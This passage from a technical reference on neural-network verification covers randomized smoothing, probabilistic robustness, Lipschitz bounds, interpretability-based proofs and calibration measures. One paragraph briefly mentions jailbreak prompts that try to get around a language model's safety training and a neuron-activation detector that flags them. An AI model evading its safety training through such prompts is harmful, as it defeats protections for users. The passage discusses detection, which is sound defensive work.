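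The guarantee applies only to $g$, not to $f$. Suppose $f$ is wrong on a region so thin that the noise almost never lands in it, and $x$ lies in this region. Then $f$ misclassifies $x$, while $g$ classifies it correctly and may have a large certified radius. A developer who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy $g$, which means running $f$ many times for each prediction.

The deployed version also has to estimate the vote, and it abstains when the vote is too close. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 noisy copies of each image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the answer of $g$, but can make the deployed version abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

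### Results on ImageNet and the cost in samples

To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class and another 100,000 to estimate $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per image on one GPU, so their 500 test images come to about 15 hours for each noise level. At the time, no other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet images.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues instead put a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of the classifier. The denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged.

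However, the denoiser's output can differ from the clean picture in ways that cause the classifier to mislabel it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that causes the most damaging differences and train the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| $L_2$ radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Denoising with a fine-tuned classifier, 2022 method | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
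|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | – | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | – | 32% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255.

Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results state of the art, but on ImageNet they compare them only with the 2022 method and certify only 100 images. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 74 successes out of 100 is about 64% to 82%, so chance could account for much of the six-point lead at radius 0.5. The improvement since 2019 is much larger and harder to attribute to chance, although it also comes from bigger models. The 2025 system combines a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million.

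Large radii need a great many samples. Even if all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound $p_A$ cannot exceed $\alpha^{1/n}$, and this limits the radius. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99.9% confidence, the limits are:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

At the speed of the 2019 experiments, the last row would take about 18 minutes per image. More noise raises the limit, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies, so their results at radius 2.0 and above must come from their higher noise level, $\sigma = 1$. At that level, accuracy on unaltered pictures is 68% instead of 79%, which probably explains why their certified accuracy falls by 16 points between 1.5 and 2.0 but by only two points between 2.0 and 2.5.

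### Why the max norm is a problem

The corners of an $L_\infty$ (max norm) region of size $\epsilon$ lie at an $L_2$ distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, where $d$ is the number of input values. A smoothing certificate of radius $R$ therefore covers the whole region only if $\epsilon \le R/\sqrt{d}$.

An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers a change of 1.16/388, or 0.003, in every value, which is less than one brightness step out of 255. Covering the 8/255 common in tests on smaller pictures would take a radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, that radius would need noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2 times the full brightness range, which would hide almost everything in the picture.

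This limits what Gaussian smoothing can prove, and the smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues also point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, so $\sigma$ can grow with the number of pixels, which offsets part of the loss. According to the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have generalised smoothing to certify regions of other shapes, but others have published negative results about the method.

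### Probabilistic robustness

Smoothing uses noise to obtain a worst-case guarantee, whereas probabilistic robustness measures how the model behaves under noise. It is the probability that the output stays correct when the input is randomly perturbed. It describes the original classifier, so there is no need to deploy a different one. Some researchers compare the output with the model's own answer on the unaltered input instead of the correct label.

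Counting failures among random samples is enough when failures are common, but it is slow when they are rare. In 2019, Webb and colleagues proposed a faster estimator based on multi-level splitting, which treats a rare failure as a chain of less rare steps. If one perturbation in ten brings a wrong class's score within some margin of the correct class's score, one in ten of those brings it closer, and so on for six steps, the failure rate is one in a million. The estimator can estimate the probability of each one-in-ten step separately. Cohen and colleagues decided against the technique because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee that holds with high probability.

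RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) samples thousands of perturbations, records the confidence score of the runner-up class each time and checks whether the scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it transforms them to be closer to normal and checks again. It then uses the fitted distribution to estimate how often the model would fail, even if few or none of the sampled perturbations caused a failure.

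*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into safe and unsafe parts and measures them exactly. On the six small networks that Exact Count could analyze within 24 hours, their results differed by at most one percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while Exact Count took between 3.5 minutes and about an hour.

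The comparison doesn't test RoMA on rare failures, where it would be most useful. The six networks failed on 10.6% to 95% of their regions, and at such rates counting failures in 10,000 random samples would usually also come within a percentage point. For rare failures, the estimate depends on the far tail of the fitted curve, and a normality check is weak evidence that the curve fits there because few samples fall in the tail.

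Levy and colleagues also ran RoMA on one ACAS Xu property for five networks. Exact Count timed out on all five, while RoMA returned scores of 97.2% to 99.2% in 10 to 15 minutes. The leading verifiers can decide such properties, but they report only whether a violation exists, not how much of the region violates the property.

For language, Levy and colleagues replaced words with others that have similar embeddings, making up to 1,000 versions of each sentence. They tested two versions of BERT-base trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. They call these large language models, although BERT-base has only 110 million parameters. The two models kept the right label on 97.2% and 96.6% of the altered sentences. The scores followed a normal distribution for only 82% and 75% of the test sentences, so the statistical argument does not cover the rest.

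A second test introduced typing errors, and the scores weren't normally distributed even after the transformation, so RoMA's estimates of 94.4% and 93.9% had no guarantee. The estimates were still accurate in this test. There are few enough single-character errors to check every one, and the exact figures were 94.6% and 93.8%.

### From one input to the whole data distribution

Each of these scores applies to a single input. To grade a whole model, evaluators usually choose a tolerance $\kappa$, such as 1%, and report the share of test inputs whose failure rate under noise is below $\kappa$. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that a looser tolerance raises the score, so results with different tolerances can't be compared.

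They propose a measure called tower robustness, which is the probability that the model answers correctly on a random perturbation of an input drawn at random from the data. This is ordinary accuracy on slightly perturbed data, and it doesn't require choosing a tolerance. "Global" in their title means that the measure is an average over the data, whereas the global properties in earlier parts of this reference apply to every input in a region.

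To bound the measure, Mu and Lim run an exact binomial test on each test input, using the same distribution as the Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose that a share $q$ of the inputs pass, meaning that the test confirms a failure rate of at most $\kappa$ with an error probability of at most $\alpha$. Tower robustness is then at least

$$(1 - \kappa)\,\frac{q - \alpha}{1 + \alpha}$$

If 95% of inputs pass with $\kappa = \alpha = 0.1$, the lower bound is 70%. If 95% also pass with both values at 0.01, the bound rises to 92%. A stricter test can therefore improve the guarantee, as long as the model still passes.

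Mu and Lim compared six training methods on 10,000 test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, a method that trains for probabilistic robustness had the highest lower bound, at over 90.6%. Training on attacked images came second, at slightly above 80%. The certified training method SABR had one of the lowest bounds, although Mu and Lim gave it credit for its deterministic proofs. Tuning a network for proofs evidently made it much less accurate under random noise.

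These bounds are approximate rather than guaranteed, because the formula requires the true value of $q$ and the experiments estimate it from test images. With 10,000 images, the estimate is probably off by about a percentage point or less, but a strict bound would have to subtract that error.

### Bounding the probability with branch and bound

When the weights are available, a verifier can calculate bounds on the probability. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem into cases by the signs of ReLU inputs, as exact verifiers do, but computes a probability range for each case instead of trying to prove the property. These ranges add up to a range for the whole problem.

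The network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ from the previous sections shows how this works. If both inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], the probability that $y \le 1$ is exactly 68.75%. Without a split, the linear bounds are $0 \le y \le x_1 + 2$. The upper bound guarantees $y \le 1$ only at $x_1 = -1$, which has probability zero, and the lower bound never rules out $y \le 1$, so the bounds on the probability are 0% and 100%.

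We now split on the sign of $z_1$. If $z_1$ is negative, then $0 \le y \le 0.5z_2 + 1$, which guarantees $y \le 1$ when $z_2 \le 0$. Both are negative on a quarter of the square, and $z_1$ is negative on half of it, so this case contributes between 25% and 50%. The case with positive $z_1$ contributes between 8.3% and 37.5%.

| Splits | Guaranteed range for $P(y \le 1)$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
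| On $z_1$ | 33.3% to 87.5% |
| On $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 68.75% exactly |

If the requirement were a probability of at least 30%, the verifier could stop after the first split. For ReLU networks, Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and always finishes.

The experiments tested whether correctly classified inputs kept their classification with a probability of at least 95% when Gaussian noise was added. The table gives the share of instances that each method decided within two minutes on networks from the 2025 verification competition. PROVEN calculates linear bounds once, without splitting, while PV splits the input ranges. For BaB-prob, the table shows the better of two splitting rules.

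| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| Component lifetime | 400–800 | 91.9% | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| CORA | 784–3,072 | 19.4% | 17.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 57.0% |

A decided instance may be a failure, as in the competition. Splitting the inputs works best when there are only five, as in exact verification.

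The bounds are deterministic in theory, but the probability of each case is the probability that several linear inequalities hold at once, which is slow to calculate exactly for Gaussian noise in many dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras estimated it by sampling, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems, so their reported results are also statistical.

That weakens the case for the method at this threshold. At the same confidence, 180 random trials without a failure show that a model fails less than 5% of the time, whatever the model's size. Calculated bounds would be more valuable for very small failure rates, where sampling needs millions of trials, and when certainty is required. The experiments with a 95% threshold don't show how the method would perform in either case.

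### Average-case against worst-case guarantees

Supporters of probabilistic robustness argue that most disturbances are not deliberate. Levy and colleagues cite a scratched camera lens and a disrupted communication link, and note that aviation guidelines call for quantified failure probabilities. Mu and Lim add that ruling out every counterexample is such a strict requirement that scores are bound to be low. A failed proof also doesn't distinguish a model that fails at one point from one that fails on half the region. Some counterexamples are inputs that no user could produce, such as points in the empty corners of the safeNLP boxes.

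The objection is that a good average can hide a failure that an attacker would find. If each input to the opening section's classifier can move by up to 0.41, just beyond the robustness radius of 0.4, the classifier fails on only 0.03% of the square, and 300 random trials have a 91% chance of finding no failure. But an attacker only has to raise both inputs as far as the region permits to reach the counterexample (0.71, 0.81).

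The gap between the effects of random noise and noise chosen by an attacker grows with the number of input dimensions. Suppose a score is the sum of $d$ pixel values, and each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$. An attacker can shift the score by $d\epsilon$. Independent uniform noise mostly cancels out and typically shifts it by $\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3d}$. For a digit image of 784 pixels, the factor is about 48. A real network isn't linear, but the same cancellation helps explain how a classifier can be nearly perfect under random noise and still fail under attack.

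Robustness scores from random sampling may not describe natural conditions, because the effects of independent noise on different pixels tend to cancel. A scratch or a change in lighting affects many neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so its effects don't cancel in this way. An average-case guarantee is only as realistic as the noise it assumes, and uniform noise in a box is used mainly for convenience. If a sensor's error statistics are known, an evaluator can sample from them, and the resulting bound on the failure rate is probably more useful than a worst-case proof over a box. If someone may choose the input on purpose, a worst-case proof is still needed, however low the failure rate is.

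## What a model's weights and architecture guarantee

Some architectures guarantee a property whatever values the network's weights take, so nobody has to verify it after training. An evaluator can also analyze the trained weights to bound how steeply the network's output can change with its input, or use an understanding of the network's internal algorithm to prove how accurate it is. Some statistics about weights and neurons also seem to correlate with a model's quality, but they don't guarantee it.

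### Properties built into the architecture

If every weight in a ReLU network is zero or positive, raising an input can't lower any number in later layers, including the output. The network is therefore monotone for every input, and remains so after retraining as long as the weights stay non-negative. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee monotonicity. For example, monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks have been disproven.

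The restriction excludes more than it needs to. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is also convex, which means that its slope along any line can only grow. It therefore can't represent diminishing returns, such as an output that rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then levels off. Designers can avoid this with activation functions that flatten out. Another way is to start with an unrestricted network $g$ whose slope in $x_1$ never falls below $-\lambda$ and use

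$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda x_1$$

The added term cancels any decline, so $f$ never falls as $x_1$ rises.

If the true relationship is monotone, a flexible monotone network should lose little accuracy. But if a drug's benefit rises with the dose and then falls, the best monotone network has to flatten out where the benefit declines, and more data won't correct the error.

An equivariant network guarantees that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way:

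$$f(T_g x) = T'_g f(x) \quad \text{for every transformation } g \text{ in a chosen group}$$

A classifier's scores usually should not change when the picture is rotated, and a network with this property is called invariant. Averaging any classifier's scores over the four quarter-turn rotations of a picture makes the classifier invariant to quarter turns, because rotating the picture only changes the order of the four terms. This takes four runs per prediction, which equivariant layers avoid by sharing weights.

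Invariance can remove information that a task needs. A network that is invariant to half turns must give identical scores to a 6 and to the same image upside down, which is a 9, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The guarantee covers only the transformations in the chosen group. Quarter turns move pixels onto other pixels, but a 10-degree rotation has to blend neighbouring pixels, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

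Familiar architectures can lack the symmetry people associate with them. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, but many convolutional networks then keep only every second value of its output, which breaks the equivariance. For example, if a layer outputs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the network keeps only zeros, but if the input shifts by one pixel, it keeps only ones.

A third option is to limit how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

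$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, describe a common method that scales down every matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit. ReLU never increases distances, so if every matrix has a norm of at most 1, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

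A small Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself restrict which labels a classifier can give. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times smaller without changing which label scores highest, but it also shrinks the gaps between the scores by the same factor, so the robustness guarantee doesn't improve. To gain robustness, training has to keep the scores far apart without letting them change quickly with the input, and this lowers accuracy. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against its own Lipschitz bound. It reached about 77% ordinary accuracy, well below that of classifiers trained without such a bound, and 58% certified accuracy at an $L_2$ radius of 36/255.

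Limiting each weight matrix's norm to 1 reduces the functions a network can represent, partly because of ReLU. A network can compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but each of its two matrices has an $L_2$ norm of $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling both norms down to 1 turns the output into $|x|/2$, although $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of only 1. An activation that sorts pairs of numbers avoids this loss, and many networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant use one.

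### Lipschitz bounds for trained networks

For a network that someone else has already trained, the simplest bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices:

$$L \le \lVert W_1 \rVert \cdot \lVert W_2 \rVert \cdots \lVert W_K \rVert$$

In the max norm, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Each layer of the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ from the earlier sections has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, but the true Lipschitz constant is 2. Depending on which units are positive, $y$ equals $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ or 0, and moving each input by up to 0.1 changes each of these by at most 0.2. Like the interval bound, the product is too large because it ignores that the two units respond to $x_2$ in opposite ways.

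The choice of norm also matters here. In the $L_2$ norm, both matrices have norm $\sqrt{2}$, and the product of their norms, 2, is exact.

A Lipschitz constant gives a robustness radius directly. If the margin $m(x)$ between the predicted class and a rival has a constant of $L$, the rival can't win at any point within a distance of

$$r = \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

The classifier from the opening section has a margin of $1.5 - h_1 + 2h_2$, which is 0.8 at (0.3, 0.4). The guaranteed radius depends on how an evaluator bounds the constant:

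| Method | Max-norm constant | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound on both scores, which may move in opposite directions | 6 for each score | 0.067 |
| Product bound on the margin | 6 | 0.133 |
| True constant of the margin | 4 | 0.200 |
| True robustness radius | – | 0.400 |

Even the true constant proves only half the radius. The margin is that steep only where $h_2$ is positive. Lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ reduces the margin fastest, but soon makes $h_2$ zero, and from there the slope is at most 2. A single constant for the whole input space can't account for this drop in slope.

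A global constant is faster to use than bound propagation, which has to start again for every input. Once an evaluator has $L$, certifying another input takes one run of the network and a division. In deep networks, however, the product of the layer norms can be too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a norm of 3 each give a bound of about 3.5 billion.

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that calculating a ReLU network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. If that layer has $k$ ReLUs, the calculation requires finding the steepest of up to $2^k$ linear pieces.

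In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a middle way that considers all the neurons together. Take any two inputs, and write $\Delta$ for the difference between the values that they produce. ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so each unit with input $z_i$ and output $h_i$ satisfies $\Delta h_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i) \ge 0$. The method looks for the smallest $L$, together with weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, for which

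$$L^2 \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2^2 - \lVert \Delta y \rVert_2^2 \ \ge\ \sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta h_i (\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i)$$

holds for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$. The right-hand side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so $L$ is a valid bound. Finding it is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. The bounds are usually much tighter than the product, but the calculation becomes expensive as the number of neurons grows.

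Attention causes a more basic problem. Kim and colleagues proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. A version with single numbers instead of vectors shows why. Suppose that three positions hold 0, $t$ and $-t$, and that the attention score between two positions is the product of their numbers. The first position holds 0, so all its scores are 0 and it attends equally to every position. If its number rises slightly, its attention shifts towards $t$ and away from $-t$. The slope of its output is

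$$\frac{2t^2 + 1}{3}$$

which is 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is not a significant limitation in practice, because a transformer's input space is finite and therefore bounded. That makes the constant finite, but it can still be too large to certify anything. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the bound for attention grows with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs.

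Kim and colleagues instead changed the architecture. Their attention layer scores two positions by the distance between their vectors and uses the same weights for queries and keys. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for all inputs, and its max-norm bound grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the text's length, so going from a thousand tokens to a million a little more than doubles the bound. This guarantee covers only the modified layer, so it doesn't help with the many language models that use dot-product attention.

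### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The methods so far treat the weights as numbers without meaning. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the algorithm the weights implement, and a correct account of that algorithm should make proofs about the model's performance shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention layer with one head and no ReLU layers.

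In the models, attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number rises by one, so almost all of it goes to the largest number, which the model then copies to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A proof in this work is a program that reads the weights and returns a number, together with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy over all inputs. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They created 102 versions of the proof. The table lists five of them, with the average bound each gives over the 151 models.

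| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ (34 million) |
| Also bound groups of cases by their worst member | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ (2 million) |
| The same, without a refinement for sums | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |
| Simplify the attention scores and the direct path further | 28.3% | $2^{21}$ |

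The first row is the true accuracy, because all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs can be checked. The proof behind the second row uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, it is enough to check 40 and the final 12 together with copies of 5, and then with copies of 9. If the model is right in all these cases, it is also right when 5 and 9 appear together. This proof takes about four million times less computation, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points below the true accuracy.

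The next step reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. To avoid checking every combination of three numbers, the program takes the worst case for different parts of the calculation separately. As in interval propagation, these worst cases may be unable to occur together. The refinement moves the average effect of a shared variable from one part to the other before taking the minimums, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

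For lists of four numbers, the brute-force proof is feasible, so the shorter proofs have no practical use yet. They would help with longer lists, because each extra number multiplies the computation brute force needs by more than 64, while the computation for the three-number proof grows only with the square of the list's length.

The main obstacle is noise, the many small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. The proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices in the attention calculation separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, a better understanding of the algorithm won't be enough to prove useful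 guarantees for larger models. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case.

### Testing the explanation itself

A compact proof can also show that an explanation is incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of how such networks work. A proof based on one of these explanations gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. A proof based on Wu and colleagues' own explanation gave a lower bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force took.

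Wu and colleagues' proof also guaranteed 0% for roughly half the networks. They examined these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the proposed algorithm. Experiments that intervene on a network's activations had been less informative. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions behind the earlier explanation on a network it could not describe, the results still supported that explanation.

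*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation of a model's mechanism on accuracy and simplicity, whichever method produced it. That seems right for high grades, but low grades are harder to interpret. Even a guarantee of 0% doesn't prove an explanation wrong, since the explanation may have been translated wastefully into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

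ReLU layers are harder to explain than attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. They found that its 512 ReLU units approximate an integral, with each unit supplying one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the relative error of the layer without running the layer on every input. The bounds were 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency of the curve, while the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. Bounds below 1 show that the explanation captures some of the layer's behavior, but these are 10 to 20 times too large, so most of the layer's precision remains unexplained.

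People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, a separate network that reconstructs the activations in many layers of a model from one shared list of features. The proof bounds the reconstruction error $\varepsilon_l$ in each layer from the error in the layer before:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error in layer } l$$

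Here $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, so errors multiply with depth, as in the product bound. The experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The method gave useful bounds for single ReLU-type layers but not for the whole model.

Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron on average. A penalty during training raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by about 20%. The higher share should make proofs easier, but nobody has yet used this approach to prove anything about a complete language model.

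Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the verifiers from the earlier sections to explanations. Many explanations identify a circuit, a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers usually check a circuit by fixing all the other components, often at zero, and comparing its outputs with the full network's on sampled inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the circuit's scores stay within a set tolerance of the full network's over a whole region of inputs. Starting from the full network, their algorithm removes components one by one and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

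They compared this with the same algorithm using sampled inputs, finding 100 circuits for each dataset.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole region | Average components, sampled / proven | Average seconds, sampled / proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
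| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

All the circuits from the new method hold over their regions because of how the algorithm selects them. It is more surprising that the sampled circuits fail so often, even though a circuit that passes needs only one to three more components. The networks are small image models. Each proof shows only that the circuit matches the network near certain inputs, so if the network is wrong there, a faithful circuit will be wrong too.

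### Statistics without guarantees

Martin and Mahoney propose judging a network without any data, using the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ for each weight matrix $W$. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. In a random matrix, they stay within a narrow range, but a well-trained network usually has a few very large ones, and the share of eigenvalues near a large value $\lambda$ falls off roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, which Martin and Mahoney associate with better training.

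With Peng, they tested this on hundreds of published models in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data* (2021). Within a family of related models, measures based on $\alpha$ correlated well with the reported test accuracies.

The correlation depends on which models are compared. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021), Martin and Mahoney analysed models that a competition had released. The shape of the spectrum predicted accuracy well among models of the same depth but could do poorly once they pooled different depths. Measures of the weights' overall size predicted accuracy well in the pooled set but could do poorly among models of the same depth. An evaluator with a single unfamiliar model doesn't know which comparison applies.

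In the best-known test on language models, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 51 pretrained transformers from eight families, including BERT and GPT-2, and hundreds more they trained themselves. Measures based on heavy tails correlated with quality more strongly than more familiar alternatives did. These models are small and old by current standards, and the study concerns average performance, so it gives little reason to trust the measures for rare or deliberately hidden behaviour.

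Another reason no such measure can guarantee accuracy is that swapping the two rows of the example classifier's output layer, along with their constants, flips every prediction without changing any eigenvalue. If the classifier's accuracy was 99%, the swap would reduce it to 1%.

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. Pei and colleagues introduced it in *DeepXplore* (2017), based on the idea from software testing that a test suite can't reveal a bug in code it never runs. Ten random inputs ran all of a network's code but activated at most about a third of its neurons. Inputs from different classes shared fewer activated neurons than inputs from the same class, which Pei and colleagues took as evidence that coverage measures the variety of a test suite. Their tool searched for inputs that raised coverage and made similar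 networks give different outputs, and it found thousands of errors.

Those errors don't show that coverage helped, because the search for disagreement can find errors on its own. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested coverage separately in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by adding a coverage reward to existing attacks. Higher coverage led to fewer detected failures, less natural inputs and predictions concentrated on fewer classes.

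Tests can cover every neuron in the example classifier and still miss a failure. The single input (0.4, 0.3) makes both hidden units positive, so one test covers 100% of the neurons, and the network correctly picks class 0. A second test at (0.3, 0.4) also passes, even though it produces the same combination of active and inactive units as the counterexample (0.8, 0.9), where the network fails.

Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied coverage in language models and found that jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, activate noticeably different neurons from ordinary prompts. A detector based on this difference classified over 90% of prompts correctly. Activations therefore look promising for monitoring, but this result doesn't show that coverage can measure whether a model has been tested enough.

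## What the shape of an output distribution shows about failures

A single answer from a language model is one draw from its output distribution. If the model answers "Canberra", the user can't tell whether it would give that answer every time or only 55% of the time. An evaluator who has the probabilities, or who samples the same question many times, can tell the difference without access to the weights. The distribution can show that a model is too confident, that its answers are unstable or too uniform, or that irrelevant wording affects them. But other factors also affect every measure of these failures.

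### Overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

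$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \lvert \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \rvert$$

If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are correct, that bin has no gap, and the ECE over all 200 answers is 0.1.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. The choice of bins can also hide miscalibration. If a model is right on all 50 answers it gives with 81% confidence but on only 35 of the 50 it gives with 89%, a single bin from 80% to 90% has an accuracy and an average confidence of 85%, so the underconfidence and overconfidence cancel out.

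The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't require bins. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are correct, it scores 0.25. It would have scored 0.21 if it had given each one 70% confidence. Lower is better, but the score mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident scores about 0.05, although it is no better calibrated than one that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident.

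A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, a number it states when asked, or the hedging in its text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated in one of these senses and badly in another. They also checked the published reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

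*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of stated confidence, gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five models did worse than the guessing baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

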